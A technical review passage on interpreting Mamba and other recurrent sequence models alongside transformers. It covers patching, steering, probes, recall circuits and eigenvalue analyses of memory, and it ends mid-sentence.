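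Attention knock-out, a transformer method, did not carry over to Mamba. It cuts the connection from one token to another by setting their attention score to minus infinity. Mamba's recurrence is linear, so one can calculate exactly what token k contributes to the output at token q and subtract it. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this, but the model could often still use information from token k. Mamba's short convolution had already mixed token k into the next three tokens' inputs, and the nonlinearity after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much of those inputs to remove.

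They settled for a less precise intervention, which hid a token from all later tokens by replacing its input to the convolution and recurrence with an average vector. Hiding the subject this way impaired recall when done in the early layers or around layers 43 to 48, where the recurrence seems to carry the subject's information to the end of the prompt.

The failed subtraction was the only one of these experiments that used the dynamics, since its formula contains the product of transition matrices between the two tokens. The patching experiments treated what a layer reads from its state as an ordinary activation. They do not show how the state preserves a subject until the model uses it.

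### Activation bottlenecks

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, claim a practical benefit from such analysis. They report that multiplying activations in one layer by constants raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 per cent, without tuning for each task. The conference abstract gives this average for five models, but the full paper gives the same figure for seven, two of which are modified versions of the same Mamba model.

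One study decomposed the weights of the 130-million-parameter Mamba into sparsely used parts and found an unusual peak at layer 20 in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model uses those parts. The researchers interpreted this peak as a bottleneck. Within the layer, they looked for "subspaces" that varied strongly across inputs and measured how much next-token accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. They then multiplied 435 subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2. The total number of subspaces, 768, matches the width of the residual stream, so each "subspace" is probably a single entry of a vector. The intervention is simple, but it changes more than three-quarters of the subspaces.

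The reported gains are hard to trust. The paper reports 17.5 per cent as its largest improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions, yet gives a higher average improvement, 23.32 per cent, for the same model. In its comparison of steering targets, IFEval accuracy is 72.5 per cent both with and without steering. The unmodified 130-million-parameter model also scores 100 per cent on LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, with the input cut to 256 tokens. On RULER, another long-text benchmark, steering added 5.8 points at 130 million parameters but only 1.7 at 2.8 billion.

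Sunku Mohan and colleagues trace much of the bottleneck to the bias term of the step size Δ, which sets how fast the state forgets by default. This would explain it in terms of dynamics, but their intervention scales activations, not this bias. Their new architecture, Stable-Mamba, does not confirm the explanation either, because it combines seven changes that they did not test separately. Changing the bias directly would test the explanation, much as Lu and colleagues scaled Δ to help Mamba with long texts.

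### Probes on frozen states

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested whether Mamba's recurrence produces sentence summaries as a by-product. They trained small classifiers on vectors from a frozen 130-million-parameter Mamba. One method used the layer outputs at the end of every 32-token patch, another averaged the outputs at all tokens, and a third used the final hidden state. For comparison, they applied the averaging method to RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size that reads text in both directions.

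| Vector given to the classifier | Sentiment (SST-2), accuracy (%) | Grammar (CoLA), correlation | Paraphrase (MRPC), accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all outputs | 84.4 | 0.253 | 71.4 |
| Outputs at patch ends | 80.5 | 0.246 | 73.0 |
| Final hidden state | 79.0 | 0.000 | 69.9 |
| RoBERTa, mean of all outputs | 87.7 | 0.475 | 76.6 |

The patch outputs did not consistently beat a plain average. On film reviews of up to 512 tokens they did much worse, with an accuracy of 73.7 per cent against 87.2 per cent for the average. The grammar classifier, when given the final state as input, labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. The final states pointed in almost the same direction for every sentence (average cosine similarity 0.9999). Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier received a nearly constant input.

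But vectors with high cosine similarity can still carry different information. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet the sign of the second entry separates them. The patch outputs were as similar as the states, yet they supported a correlation of 0.246 on grammar. The final state itself reached 79 per cent on sentiment, which it could not have done if it were the same for every example.

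The method also discards most of the state before classification. Wagh and Singh averaged each channel's 16 state numbers into one, whereas Mamba's own readout weights them differently at every token. Hossain and colleagues trained a decoder on Mamba's hidden states and found that the states lost some kinds of token more often than others, but did not lose everything. The negative result is therefore good evidence against this way of reading the state, but it does little to show that the state contains nothing useful.

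Wagh and Singh propose an explanation based on the dynamics, in which the transition matrices contract every state towards the same few directions. Contraction alone cannot do this, because it removes the influence of the starting state but not that of the text. They add that the writes all point in roughly the same direction. This could produce the effect, but they leave the spectral analysis that would test it to future work.

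They tried changing the update rule by removing half of the part of each write parallel to the current state. The states remained just as similar and became less useful for judging whether sentences have similar meanings. The model had not learned to work with the changed rule, so this failure is weak evidence about the original one.

### A lens for the hidden state

Measuring how the state affects the output is a better way to read it. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, calculated the derivative of the final layer's residual stream with respect to each layer's hidden state and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix is a lens that converts a state into a ranking of words. They built the same kind of lens for the residual stream and tested whether each lens could reveal an intermediate concept that the prompt does not name.

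The table gives results for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on five of the six task families. A score of 1 would mean the right word always ranked first in at least one layer. The last column shows the scores when the two readings are scaled to equal length and added.

| Task | Residual stream | Hidden state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
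| Correcting a typo | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

In one prompt, the model has to complete a sentence about the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. "Seattle" appeared in both lenses as soon as the model had read "Needle". While the model read "its northern border", "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in the residual stream at every layer, but it stayed first in layer 28's state until the end of the prompt. But for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never entered the state's top 100, although the model answered correctly.

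This lens uses the dynamics because its derivative includes the state's effect on the same layer's later states, and therefore the transition matrices. A reduced version leaves out the paths through those later states. After Mamba had read a list of 80 words, the full lens found 7.5 of the earlier words on average and the reduced one found 7.8, so including later states did not help in this test. The average over prompts also hides how long any particular content lasts.

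Reading a concept from the state is easier than changing the model's answer by editing that concept. Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept with another, such as Brazil with Mexico, and checked whether the model then gave the answer that fits the new one. Editing the state of Mamba-3 produced that answer in 19 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 for a control direction. In Mamba-2, it worked in only 1 of 90 trials, even though concepts were very easy to read from the state. With a different editing formula, changing only the state of Mamba-3 succeeded in 16 trials, while changing the state and the residual stream together succeeded in none. The two edits can therefore interfere with each other, whereas Paulo and colleagues saw only partial overlap. Wang and Reid applied their edits at every token of the prompt, so the results do not show how long a single edit would last.

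### How long an edit lasts

None of the Mamba and RWKV studies described here compared how long an edit lasted with the lifetime predicted from the transition matrices. In Mamba-2, the prediction is one number per head, the product of the decay factors since the edit.

A researcher could add a steering vector to the slow heads in one run and to the fast heads in another, then feed the model the same fixed text in both. If the steered layer's state carries the effect, the effect should fade along with the vector. If the effect lasts longer, the states of higher layers must be carrying it, because with a fixed text the model cannot be following its own earlier words. This test would also show whether the French story depended on a slow direction. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) came closest to such a test, using a formula that carries an edit forward through the forget gates. The formula predicted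 the edit's effect well in a Gated DeltaNet layer of a hybrid model, but not in Mamba-2.

One could also train separate probes on the slow and fast parts of the state to see which part still encodes a name after 1,000 tokens. Deleting a single direction would be a weaker test because the information can remain elsewhere in the state. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a new probe trained after such a deletion recovered the original accuracy.

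## Whether state-space models and transformers learn the same mechanisms

Many of the tools for reading and steering transformers also work on Mamba, perhaps because the two kinds of network compute much the same things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues introduced a general form of this idea, the universality hypothesis, in which different networks that learn similar tasks converge on similar features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as a closing bracket or a topic. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out part of the computation. The hypothesis can apply to networks that differ in random seed, size, language or architecture, but this section covers only differences in architecture.

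A Mamba and a transformer would support the hypothesis if they resembled each other about as closely as two transformers with different random seeds, and if interventions showed the same steps in the same order in both. Two equally accurate models that went through different intermediate steps would count against it. However, some similarity is unavoidable. Two models that learn from the same text will both represent commas, and any model that recalls a value must somehow connect it with its key. A loose enough description fits every network that can do the task, so a match is stronger evidence when the description is more detailed.

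### Features in the residual stream

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with a 160-million-parameter Pythia, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training dataset. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Here, each vector had 768 numbers and each layer's dictionary had 24,576 features.

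They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature i, they then took the highest correlation with any Mamba feature j:

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, v_j)

where v_i lists the activations of feature i over all tokens. A correlation of 1 means that two features rise and fall together, and 0 means that their activations have no linear relation.

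| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Features from a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity. Matching features appeared at similar relative depths, so layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually matched something near layer 10 of Mamba's 24. The same comparison with a small RWKV-4 gave slightly lower correlations.

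Simple features raise the average considerably. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a digit or a punctuation mark. Features for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below 0.2 rarely had a recognisable meaning. The comparison between seeds largely controls for this because it starts from the same Pythia features, but it does not control for the number of candidate matches. The search covered 24 dictionaries in Mamba and 12 in the second Pythia, so each feature had twice as many chances of a match in Mamba.

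The correlation between the two models' features is fairly strong evidence that the models represent similar things. But it only shows that the features are active on similar inputs, not how either model uses them. The features also come from the residual stream, so the result does not show how either model carries information from one token to the next.

### Induction circuits and the off-by-one write

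The best-studied circuit in transformers performs induction, which means predicting B after A when A B appeared earlier in the text. It uses two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at B also records that A came just before it. When A appears again, the second head finds the position that followed the earlier A and copies B from there.

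Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues searched for its circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change spread only along chosen paths. They replaced B with another token in one run and inserted activations from that run into the normal one. Replacing the hidden state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B, its score before the softmax, by 8 to 10 on average. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.

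Wang and colleagues then looked for the token at which layer 17 stored B. Replacing the input to the layer's recurrence at A or at B had no effect, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9 to 17. The short convolution had brought A and B together at that later token. They call this the off-by-one motif. Mamba could have stored the pair at B, where the convolution already covers both tokens, and they do not know why it stores the pair one token later.

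The circuits are similar in outline, since both models join A to B and look up the pair when A returns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the match is qualitative. Because layer 17 stores the pair with a delay, an attempt to delete it from the hidden state right after B would come too early.

### A partial circuit for names

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a longer chain of steps in a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. Given "Anna, Ben and Carla went to the shop. Carla and Anna gave a book to", the model should answer "Ben", the name that occurs only once. It answered about 96 per cent of the paper's prompts correctly.

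They blocked the flow of task information between tokens in every layer, then unblocked one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90 per cent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set they found this way, and layer 39 always came first. Its convolution shifted each name one token later before the recurrence stored it. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift in their smaller Mamba on this task, so it is not limited to induction or to one model.

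Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also swapped names by editing the input to layer 39's recurrence. They averaged this input for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model then preferred the new name in more than 95 per cent of cases. The averages worked equally well across the three positions in the first sentence but did not transfer well to names in the second. Some layer before 39 must therefore mark names as new or repeated.

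This is only part of a circuit, because it doesn't explain how the earlier layers mark repeated names or how the later ones turn the stored name into an answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also did not compare it step by step with the known transformer circuit for the task. Their results show that methods for finding circuits work on Mamba, but are weaker evidence that Mamba and transformers learn the same circuits.

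### Similar accuracy with different intermediate steps

Arora, Rathi and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. They trained small two-layer models of several architectures on associative recall, using texts that each contained 32 key-value pairs.

They corrupted the relevant key in the list, removing the information needed to answer, then restored the original activations at a single position between the two layers. If restoring them at the value corrects the answer, the first layer has moved the key to the value's position, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring them at the final query corrects it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer in per cent for the widest models. Based is an architecture that alternates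 short convolutions with linear attention.

| Model | Uncorrupted | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

On this evidence, Mamba and DeltaNet do in one layer what softmax attention and Based do across two. Based relies on linear attention but uses two layers like the transformer, so the difference is not between transformers and recurrent models.

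Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers and found that, in nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution moved the key's information to the next key in the list. That next key is the token right after the value, the same off-by-one position that Wang and colleagues found in a pretrained model. Arora and colleagues therefore conclude that Mamba performs induction after all, in the broad sense of first joining key and value and then retrieving the pair. The study is evidence for universality if a circuit is defined only by these two stages, but evidence against it if the definition also includes the positions and layers involved.

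The convolution matters because of the update rule. A layer writes k_t v_tᵀ, computing k_t and v_t from the vector at token t, so a single write can store a pair only if that vector already contains information about both tokens. Either a convolution within the layer or an earlier layer has to provide this information. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or shortened it to one token, Mamba failed at recall. A two-token convolution was enough, even though the first layer then cannot bring a key to the token after its value, so the task does not require the off-by-one delay.

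A second recall task uses a grammar to link keys to values that need not be next to each other. Mamba learned this task without its convolution, and the widest model assigned the correct answer a probability of 93.4 per cent. Restoring activations at the value now repaired the answer, so the model had switched to the two-layer method of a transformer. The mechanism depends on the available components and the task as well as the architecture.

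### Learning rates and the role of the convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, warn that such comparisons can confuse what a model can represent with what training finds. In more than 3,000 training runs, attention did well over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range that a coarse search can miss. With good tuning, a one-layer Mamba solved a recall task with several queries. A one-layer transformer needed an added convolution to do better than guessing. They also report that Mamba tolerates the removal of its convolution, which conflicts with the Stanford result.

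Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tried to settle such questions by changing one component at a time. Their one-layer models all had a state of 1,024 numbers and had to recall values from 32 key-value pairs. The table gives the share of correct answers before they tuned the learning rate for individual models. A strategy that ignores which value goes with which key would get about 0.07.

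| Model | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 without its removal term | 0.390 | 0.958 |

The convolution had a larger effect than the transition matrix. RWKV-7's removal term, its version of the delta rule, raised the score by 0.26 without the convolution (0.32 in a repeat experiment) and by 0.03 with it.

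Tuning the learning rate shrank the convolution's advantage in Gated DeltaNet from 0.47 to 0.13, with best scores of 0.870 without a convolution and 0.999 with one. Mamba-2 without a convolution never exceeded 0.172. In these experiments, Okpekpe and Orvieto's warning therefore applies strongly to Gated DeltaNet but hardly at all to Mamba-2. The experiments come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the models have only about 29,000 parameters. The preprint's Mamba-2 also scored well below the official implementation, which reached 0.867 at the same state size.

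Without a convolution, one layer cannot store a pair in a single write, yet the scores are still above 0.07. The transition matrices may offer another way to store the pair. In all of these models, the value's token sets how the state from the preceding key decays, so what the key wrote can come to carry information about the value. Softmax attention never modifies an old entry, which would explain why a single softmax layer fails. Boesch and Wee did not test this explanation.

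In a second experiment, they placed only four pairs at the start of a text and filled the gap before the query with distractors. Attention had perfect accuracy, while the recurrent models performed at chance at every length from 64 to 256 tokens. Limited capacity cannot explain this failure, since similar models had stored 32 pairs. When training varied the distance between pairs and query, a bidirectional Gated DeltaNet with a convolution passed 80 per cent accuracy in 7 of 10 runs on texts of 64 tokens. A forward-only version with extra supervised queries did so in 5 of 10. Failure at recall is therefore not good evidence that an architecture lacks the mechanism.

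### Recall as hashing

How much a recurrent layer can recall depends on how well it compresses its keys and values. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked this out for a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates, decay or nonlinearities, which amounts to linear attention after a convolution over two tokens. Their circuit works in four steps:

1. The convolution puts the previous token and the current one side by side in one vector.
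2. The layer adds the current token to the state, using the previous token as its key.
3. When a key appears as the query, the layer multiplies the state by it, which returns the stored value plus interference from other pairs.
4. The output layer picks the vocabulary item closest to the result.

A layer with one dimension per vocabulary item would have no interference. Real layers compress a vocabulary of V items into far fewer dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this can work, because V vectors can all be orthogonal to one another to within an error of ε in about (log V)/ε² dimensions. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, which stores entries under shortened codes with a small risk of confusing them.

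Treating the interference as random noise, they derive the probability of correct recall:

p ≈ Φ(√(N D / (a F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here F is the number of pairs, D the width of the model, N the number of state entries per channel, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 1.25 for several. With N = D = 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives these predictions for a single query:

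| Pairs in the text | Predicted recall (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 | more than 99.9 |
| 64 | 97 |
| 128 | 81 |
| 256 | 44 |

A vocabulary of 50,000 would lower recall of 64 pairs to 84 per cent. To keep recall constant, N × D must grow in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The same paper proves that no model with a fixed-size state and fixed numerical precision can improve on this rate of growth.

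The trained weights support the account. Many different weight matrices can implement the same circuit, so Koren and colleagues compared products of matrices that are the same in every implementation. In a trained linear model, these products had almost exactly the predicted pattern: the query matched stored keys, and the output read only stored values. Recall failed completely without the convolution. Accuracy in full Mamba models followed the same curve, but only after the researchers fitted a smaller value of a, so the evidence for the circuit is weaker in those models. Their results also use the best of several training runs, which is appropriate for a claim about capacity but doesn't show how often training produces the circuit.

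### Mamba drawn as attention

The parallel form of Mamba-2, with its table of similarities and decay factors, has a counterpart in the original Mamba, which needs a separate table for every channel. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf described these hidden attention matrices in 2024. As Nguyen and colleagues write them for one channel with decay rate a, token i contributes to the output at a later token t with the weight

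(q_t · k_i) Δ_i exp(−a (Δ_(i+1) + … + Δ_t))

The exponential is the decay since token i, and the step size Δ_i sets how strongly the layer wrote that token. The table is exact for the recurrence, but a plot of it can mislead readers used to transformer attention plots.

Unlike softmax weights, hidden attention weights can be negative and add up to any number. With weights of 1 and −1 on the values 2 and 5, the layer returns −3, which is outside the range from 2 to 5. Falcon-Mamba-7B has 4,096 channels per layer, each with its own table of weights, and a plot that averages these tables can hide positive and negative weights that cancel.

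The plot omits the rest of the block, including the output gate and the convolution. Because of the convolution, a column labelled "B" represents a mix of B and the tokens before it. In the induction circuit, the weight on the pair A B would appear in the column for the token after B, so a reader could easily conclude that the model is attending to an irrelevant word.

The plot also doesn't show the hidden state, through which earlier tokens affect later ones. If a channel has 16 state numbers, the weights that later tokens give to earlier ones form a block of rank at most 16. However long the text, every row of that block is a weighted sum of at most 16 independent rows. Softmax attention has no recurrent state to impose this limit.

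### The first token as an attractor over layers

Nguyen and colleagues used hidden attention to look for attention sinks, a pattern first seen in transformers, where later tokens give much of their weight to the first token. They sampled 200 channels per layer in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Averaged over layers, the first token scored higher than any other position. The formula for the weights suggests that the first token can dominate only if the decay since the start of the text is weak or the layer wrote that token very strongly.

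In their theorem, where time runs over layers rather than tokens, every later token's vector converges to the first token's vector or its negative. Similar results exist for attention, but Nguyen and colleagues report that almost all the methods used to prove them fail for Mamba. Those proofs rely on softmax weights being positive, so that each token pulls others towards itself. In Mamba, weights can be negative, which pushes tokens away. Each channel also has its own weight, so one token's pull on another need not point along the line between them.

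They avoid the problem by first considering starting points at which all interactions are positive, and showing that the interactions then stay positive through all layers. They extend the result to other starting points one token at a time. A token could also come to rest in a direction where the first token's pull vanishes. To rule this out, they linearise the dynamics at such a resting point, as in the analysis of sentiment networks, and find a positive eigenvalue. In continuous time this makes the point a saddle, so almost no starting points lead there.

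The theorem assumes that all channels share one decay rate and one step size, which reduces the separate channel weights to a single number. The proof therefore covers negative weights but not weights that differ between channels. In simulations without this assumption, the first token's vector also moved, usually towards a single coordinate axis, and most other tokens still gathered in one or two clusters.

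The measurements in Falcon-Mamba-7B support the theorem only indirectly, because they show hidden attention weights concentrating on the first token, whereas the theorem is about the tokens' vectors becoming parallel. These vectors cannot all have become parallel in a working language model, because the model would then make at most two different predictions. So although Mamba and transformers both have attention sinks, it is not yet clear that the same process causes them.

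### Where the match between architectures stops

Comparing the recall circuits by location shows how far the similarity goes:

| Model | What joins key and value | Where the model stores the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | Attention in an earlier layer | At the value |
| Based | A separate convolution layer | At the value |
| Mamba | The convolution inside the block | Usually one token after the value |
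| Mamba without convolution, grammar task | An earlier recurrent layer | At the value |
| Simplified Mamba, convolution over two tokens | The convolution | At the value |

In these studies, different architectures had similar features and broadly similar circuits, but often stored information at different layers and tokens. A circuit known from transformers is therefore a reasonable guide to which steps to look for in a recurrent model, but researchers have to use interventions to find where those steps occur. The evidence comes from small models. The largest pretrained model with a traced circuit has 370 million parameters, and most of the recall results come from networks that were not trained on language.

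## Softmax attention written as a recurrent system

A softmax layer also has exact recurrent forms, but their state either grows with the text or has infinitely many entries. Unlike Mamba's decay factors, the eigenvalues of the infinite form's transition matrix do not describe the layer's memory, because they depend on an arbitrary choice in how one writes the equations. That choice does not affect the layer's outputs.

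### The cache as the state

The simplest choice, as noted at the start, is to call the growing key-value cache the state.

Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, use this view to explain a difference between transformers and recurrent models in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the larger model has to return to an earlier state. A transformer does this by deleting the last entries of its cache. A recurrent model has overwritten its earlier states, so it needs a saved copy or has to recompute them.

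The key-value cache contains all its earlier states, so the older fixed-point methods have little to analyse. How the layer uses earlier inputs depends entirely on the readout, which compares the query with the stored keys.

### Expanding the exponential

The second form applies the derivation of linear attention to softmax itself. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, start from the Taylor series

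exp(q · k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2 + (q · k)³/6 + …

Each power splits into a query part and a key part. For q = (a, b) and k = (x, y), for example,

(q · k)² = a²x² + 2abxy + b²y²

which is the dot product of (a², √2ab, b²) and (x², √2xy, y²). Every term of the series is therefore a linear-attention layer with its own running sum. The term of order n stores products of n key entries together with the values, and the readout weights it by 1/n!. The first-order term on its own is linear attention without a feature map. The numerator of softmax attention is the sum of all these layers.

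The states grow quickly with the order. These are the sizes for keys and values with 128 entries each, counting every distinct product once:

| Order | What the state pairs with the values | Numbers in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (a plain sum of values) | 128 |
| 1 | Single key entries | 16,384 |
| 2 | Products of two key entries | 1.06 million |
| 3 | Products of three | 45.8 million |
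| 10 | Products of ten | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |

A key-value cache would reach the size of the tenth-order state only after roughly 230 trillion tokens, so it is far smaller for any real text. It also loses no information, because the infinite state after T tokens is a sum of T outer products, which the T keys and values determine.

Cutting the series short mainly costs the layer its sharp retrieval. Suppose that one token in a text matches the query with a score (the value of q · k after scaling) of 5 or 10, and that 1,000 other tokens score 0. The matching token then receives this share of the total weight:

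| Terms kept | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order 1 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Up to order 2 | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Up to order 3 | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| Up to order 10 | 12.8% | 92.8% |
| All (softmax) | 12.9% | 95.7% |

Truncation also gives the wrong weights to negative scores. At order 2, a score of −5 gets a weight of 1 − 5 + 12.5 = 8.5, while a score of 0 gets a weight of 1. The truncated layer would give more weight to a key that points away from the query than to one orthogonal to it.

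Mongaras and Larson trained language models with about 300 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, adding the terms of the exponential's Taylor series one order at a time. The training loss fell smoothly from that of linear attention to that of softmax, and the difference from softmax was negligible with all terms up to order 10. A tenth-order recurrent state would be far too large to store, but the parallel form needs only the powers of q · k. The experiment therefore shows how many terms matter for average loss at this scale, but it doesn't show that a recurrent network of practical size could match softmax.

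Mongaras and Larson also added higher powers to linear attention with feature maps, including the map of Katharopoulos and colleagues. This lowered the loss but never closed the gap to softmax. They suspect that the maps confine queries and keys to part of the space, such as vectors with positive entries, and that higher powers cannot undo this.

### One eigenvalue per token

*Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) uses the infinite expansion to compare softmax attention with linear attention, SSMs and some gated recurrent networks. Its dynamical systems framework puts them all in the form that the recurrent layers already share, in which a transition matrix multiplies the old state, the layer adds a write, and a linear readout gives the output.

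Softmax attention also divides by a normaliser, the sum of the exponentials:

η_t = Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i)

Sieber and colleagues build this division into the state. With φ as the infinite feature map, the layer becomes

S_t = (η_(t−1)/η_t) S_(t−1) + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ / η_t

o_tᵀ = φ(q_t)ᵀ S_t

The ratio in the first line rescales the old state from the previous normaliser to the current one. The transition matrix is therefore a single number times the identity, and all of its infinitely many eigenvalues equal

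λ_t = η_(t−1)/η_t

In softmax attention, the eigenvalue λ_t can exceed 1, whereas a Mamba-2 head, which also has one eigenvalue per token, is built to keep it between 0 and 1. λ_t is the ratio of two normalisers that use different queries, so it exceeds 1 whenever the current query matches the text less well in total than the previous query did.

Matching softmax exactly requires an infinite state, so the framework predicts that larger finite states should approximate it more closely. When Sieber and colleagues enlarged the state of linear attention, its accuracy on an associative-recall task approached that of softmax. They also propose norm attention, which replaces the normaliser with a learned function of the current token. In models with 70 million parameters trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 17.42 with linear attention, 16.43 with norm attention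 and 13.15 with softmax.

### Spectra near one and near zero

In *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) used the framework to compare what information different layers retain. They trained six architectures: S4, the LRU, Mamba-2, softmax attention, linear attention and norm attention. S4 and the LRU each use the same transition matrix at every token. For every token of the test sequences, they recorded the eigenvalues in each layer and head.

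Three of the five tasks Rickenbach and colleagues used require long memory: evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying film reviews byte by byte, and classifying images pixel by pixel. The models that did well on these tasks had many eigenvalues close to 1, at least in the first layer. The other two tasks, associative recall and predicting Wikipedia text, require a model to pick out a few relevant items, and the models that did well on them had more eigenvalues close to 0. The researchers interpret values near 1 as long memory and values near 0 as selective forgetting.

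Only the attention layers had eigenvalues above 1. Softmax attention had a nearly even mixture of very low and very high eigenvalues, which Rickenbach and colleagues describe as a cycle of forgetting and re-amplifying earlier content. They also saw low eigenvalues in Olmo-3, a pretrained transformer with 7 billion parameters. Nearly a quarter of the heads in its first layers showed what they call selective forgetting, and the pattern became more pronounced in deeper layers.

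They also changed the architectures to see how the eigenvalues would respond:

- An explicit output gate generally moved eigenvalues away from 0, as if the gate had taken over the selection.
- A short convolution moved them towards 0. With it, a single layer of softmax attention or Mamba-2 could solve the recall task, which neither could do without it.
- Fixing the step size in Mamba-2's transition matrix kept its eigenvalues close to 1 and made its accuracy on the nested lists similar to S4's.

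The patterns held across several random seeds. Rickenbach and colleagues caution that all models did rather poorly on the nested lists and that their analysis leaves out other components, such as position embeddings.

The interpretation is sound, within its limits, for S4, the LRU and Mamba-2, because those eigenvalues are the factors by which the layer shrinks what it has stored. Attention needs a separate argument because it stores keys and values and never shrinks them.

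### Moving the normaliser

Katharopoulos and colleagues wrote linear attention with the normaliser in the readout, and the same works for softmax:

M_t = M_(t−1) + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

o_tᵀ = φ(q_t)ᵀ M_t / η_t

The outputs are the same as in the previous version, but every eigenvalue is now 1. The two states differ only by a factor, S_t = M_t/η_t. Dividing the state by any other sequence of positive numbers would work equally well, so we can choose any positive eigenvalues for a softmax layer without changing its outputs.

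A small example shows how misleading the ratio can be. Suppose the exponentiated query-key scores are 2 for token 1 with its own key, 6 and 2 for token 2 with the first two keys, and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for token 3 with the first three keys.

| Token | Normaliser η | Eigenvalue, normaliser in the state | Eigenvalue, normaliser in the readout | Weight of token 1 in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – | 1 |
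| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Token 1 contributes 75 per cent of the second output. The query at that step matches token 1 so well that it raises the normaliser, which lowers the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is read as a measure of memory, the layer instead appears to forget three-quarters of token 1 at the second step and amplify what is left fourfold at the third.

This suggests another explanation for the mixture of very low and very high eigenvalues in softmax attention. Suppose none of the first 100 tokens is relevant to a head's query, so all scores are 0 and the normaliser is 100. If the next query matches one earlier token with a score of 10, the normaliser jumps to about 22,100 and the eigenvalue is 0.005. If the query after that matches nothing, the eigenvalue is about 217. Every successful retrieval produces such a pair. Recall and language modelling involve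 frequent retrieval, so low eigenvalues on those tasks may indicate the steps where a head's attention to earlier tokens is most selective.

Attention weights could distinguish the two explanations. If a low eigenvalue marks retrieval, the output at that token should draw on a few earlier tokens. If it marks forgetting, the tokens before that one should lose influence on later outputs.

An eigenvalue near 1 is also ambiguous, because it may reflect only the length of the text. If successive queries match the text about equally well, the ratio is roughly (t − 1)/t because the normaliser gains one more term, which gives 0.999 at token 1,000.

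Whether the state has a fixed point depends on where the normalization is placed. If one token repeats indefinitely, M grows without bound, as the state of plain linear attention does, but S converges to φ(k) vᵀ / exp(q · k). The output approaches v in both cases.

### The influence of an earlier token

Rickenbach and colleagues prove that an earlier token's contribution to a later output contains the product of all the eigenvalues in between, and they call these products the gains from input to output. For softmax attention the product from token j to token t collapses to η_j/η_t. But the write at token j contains the factor 1/η_j, which cancels the numerator, and what remains is

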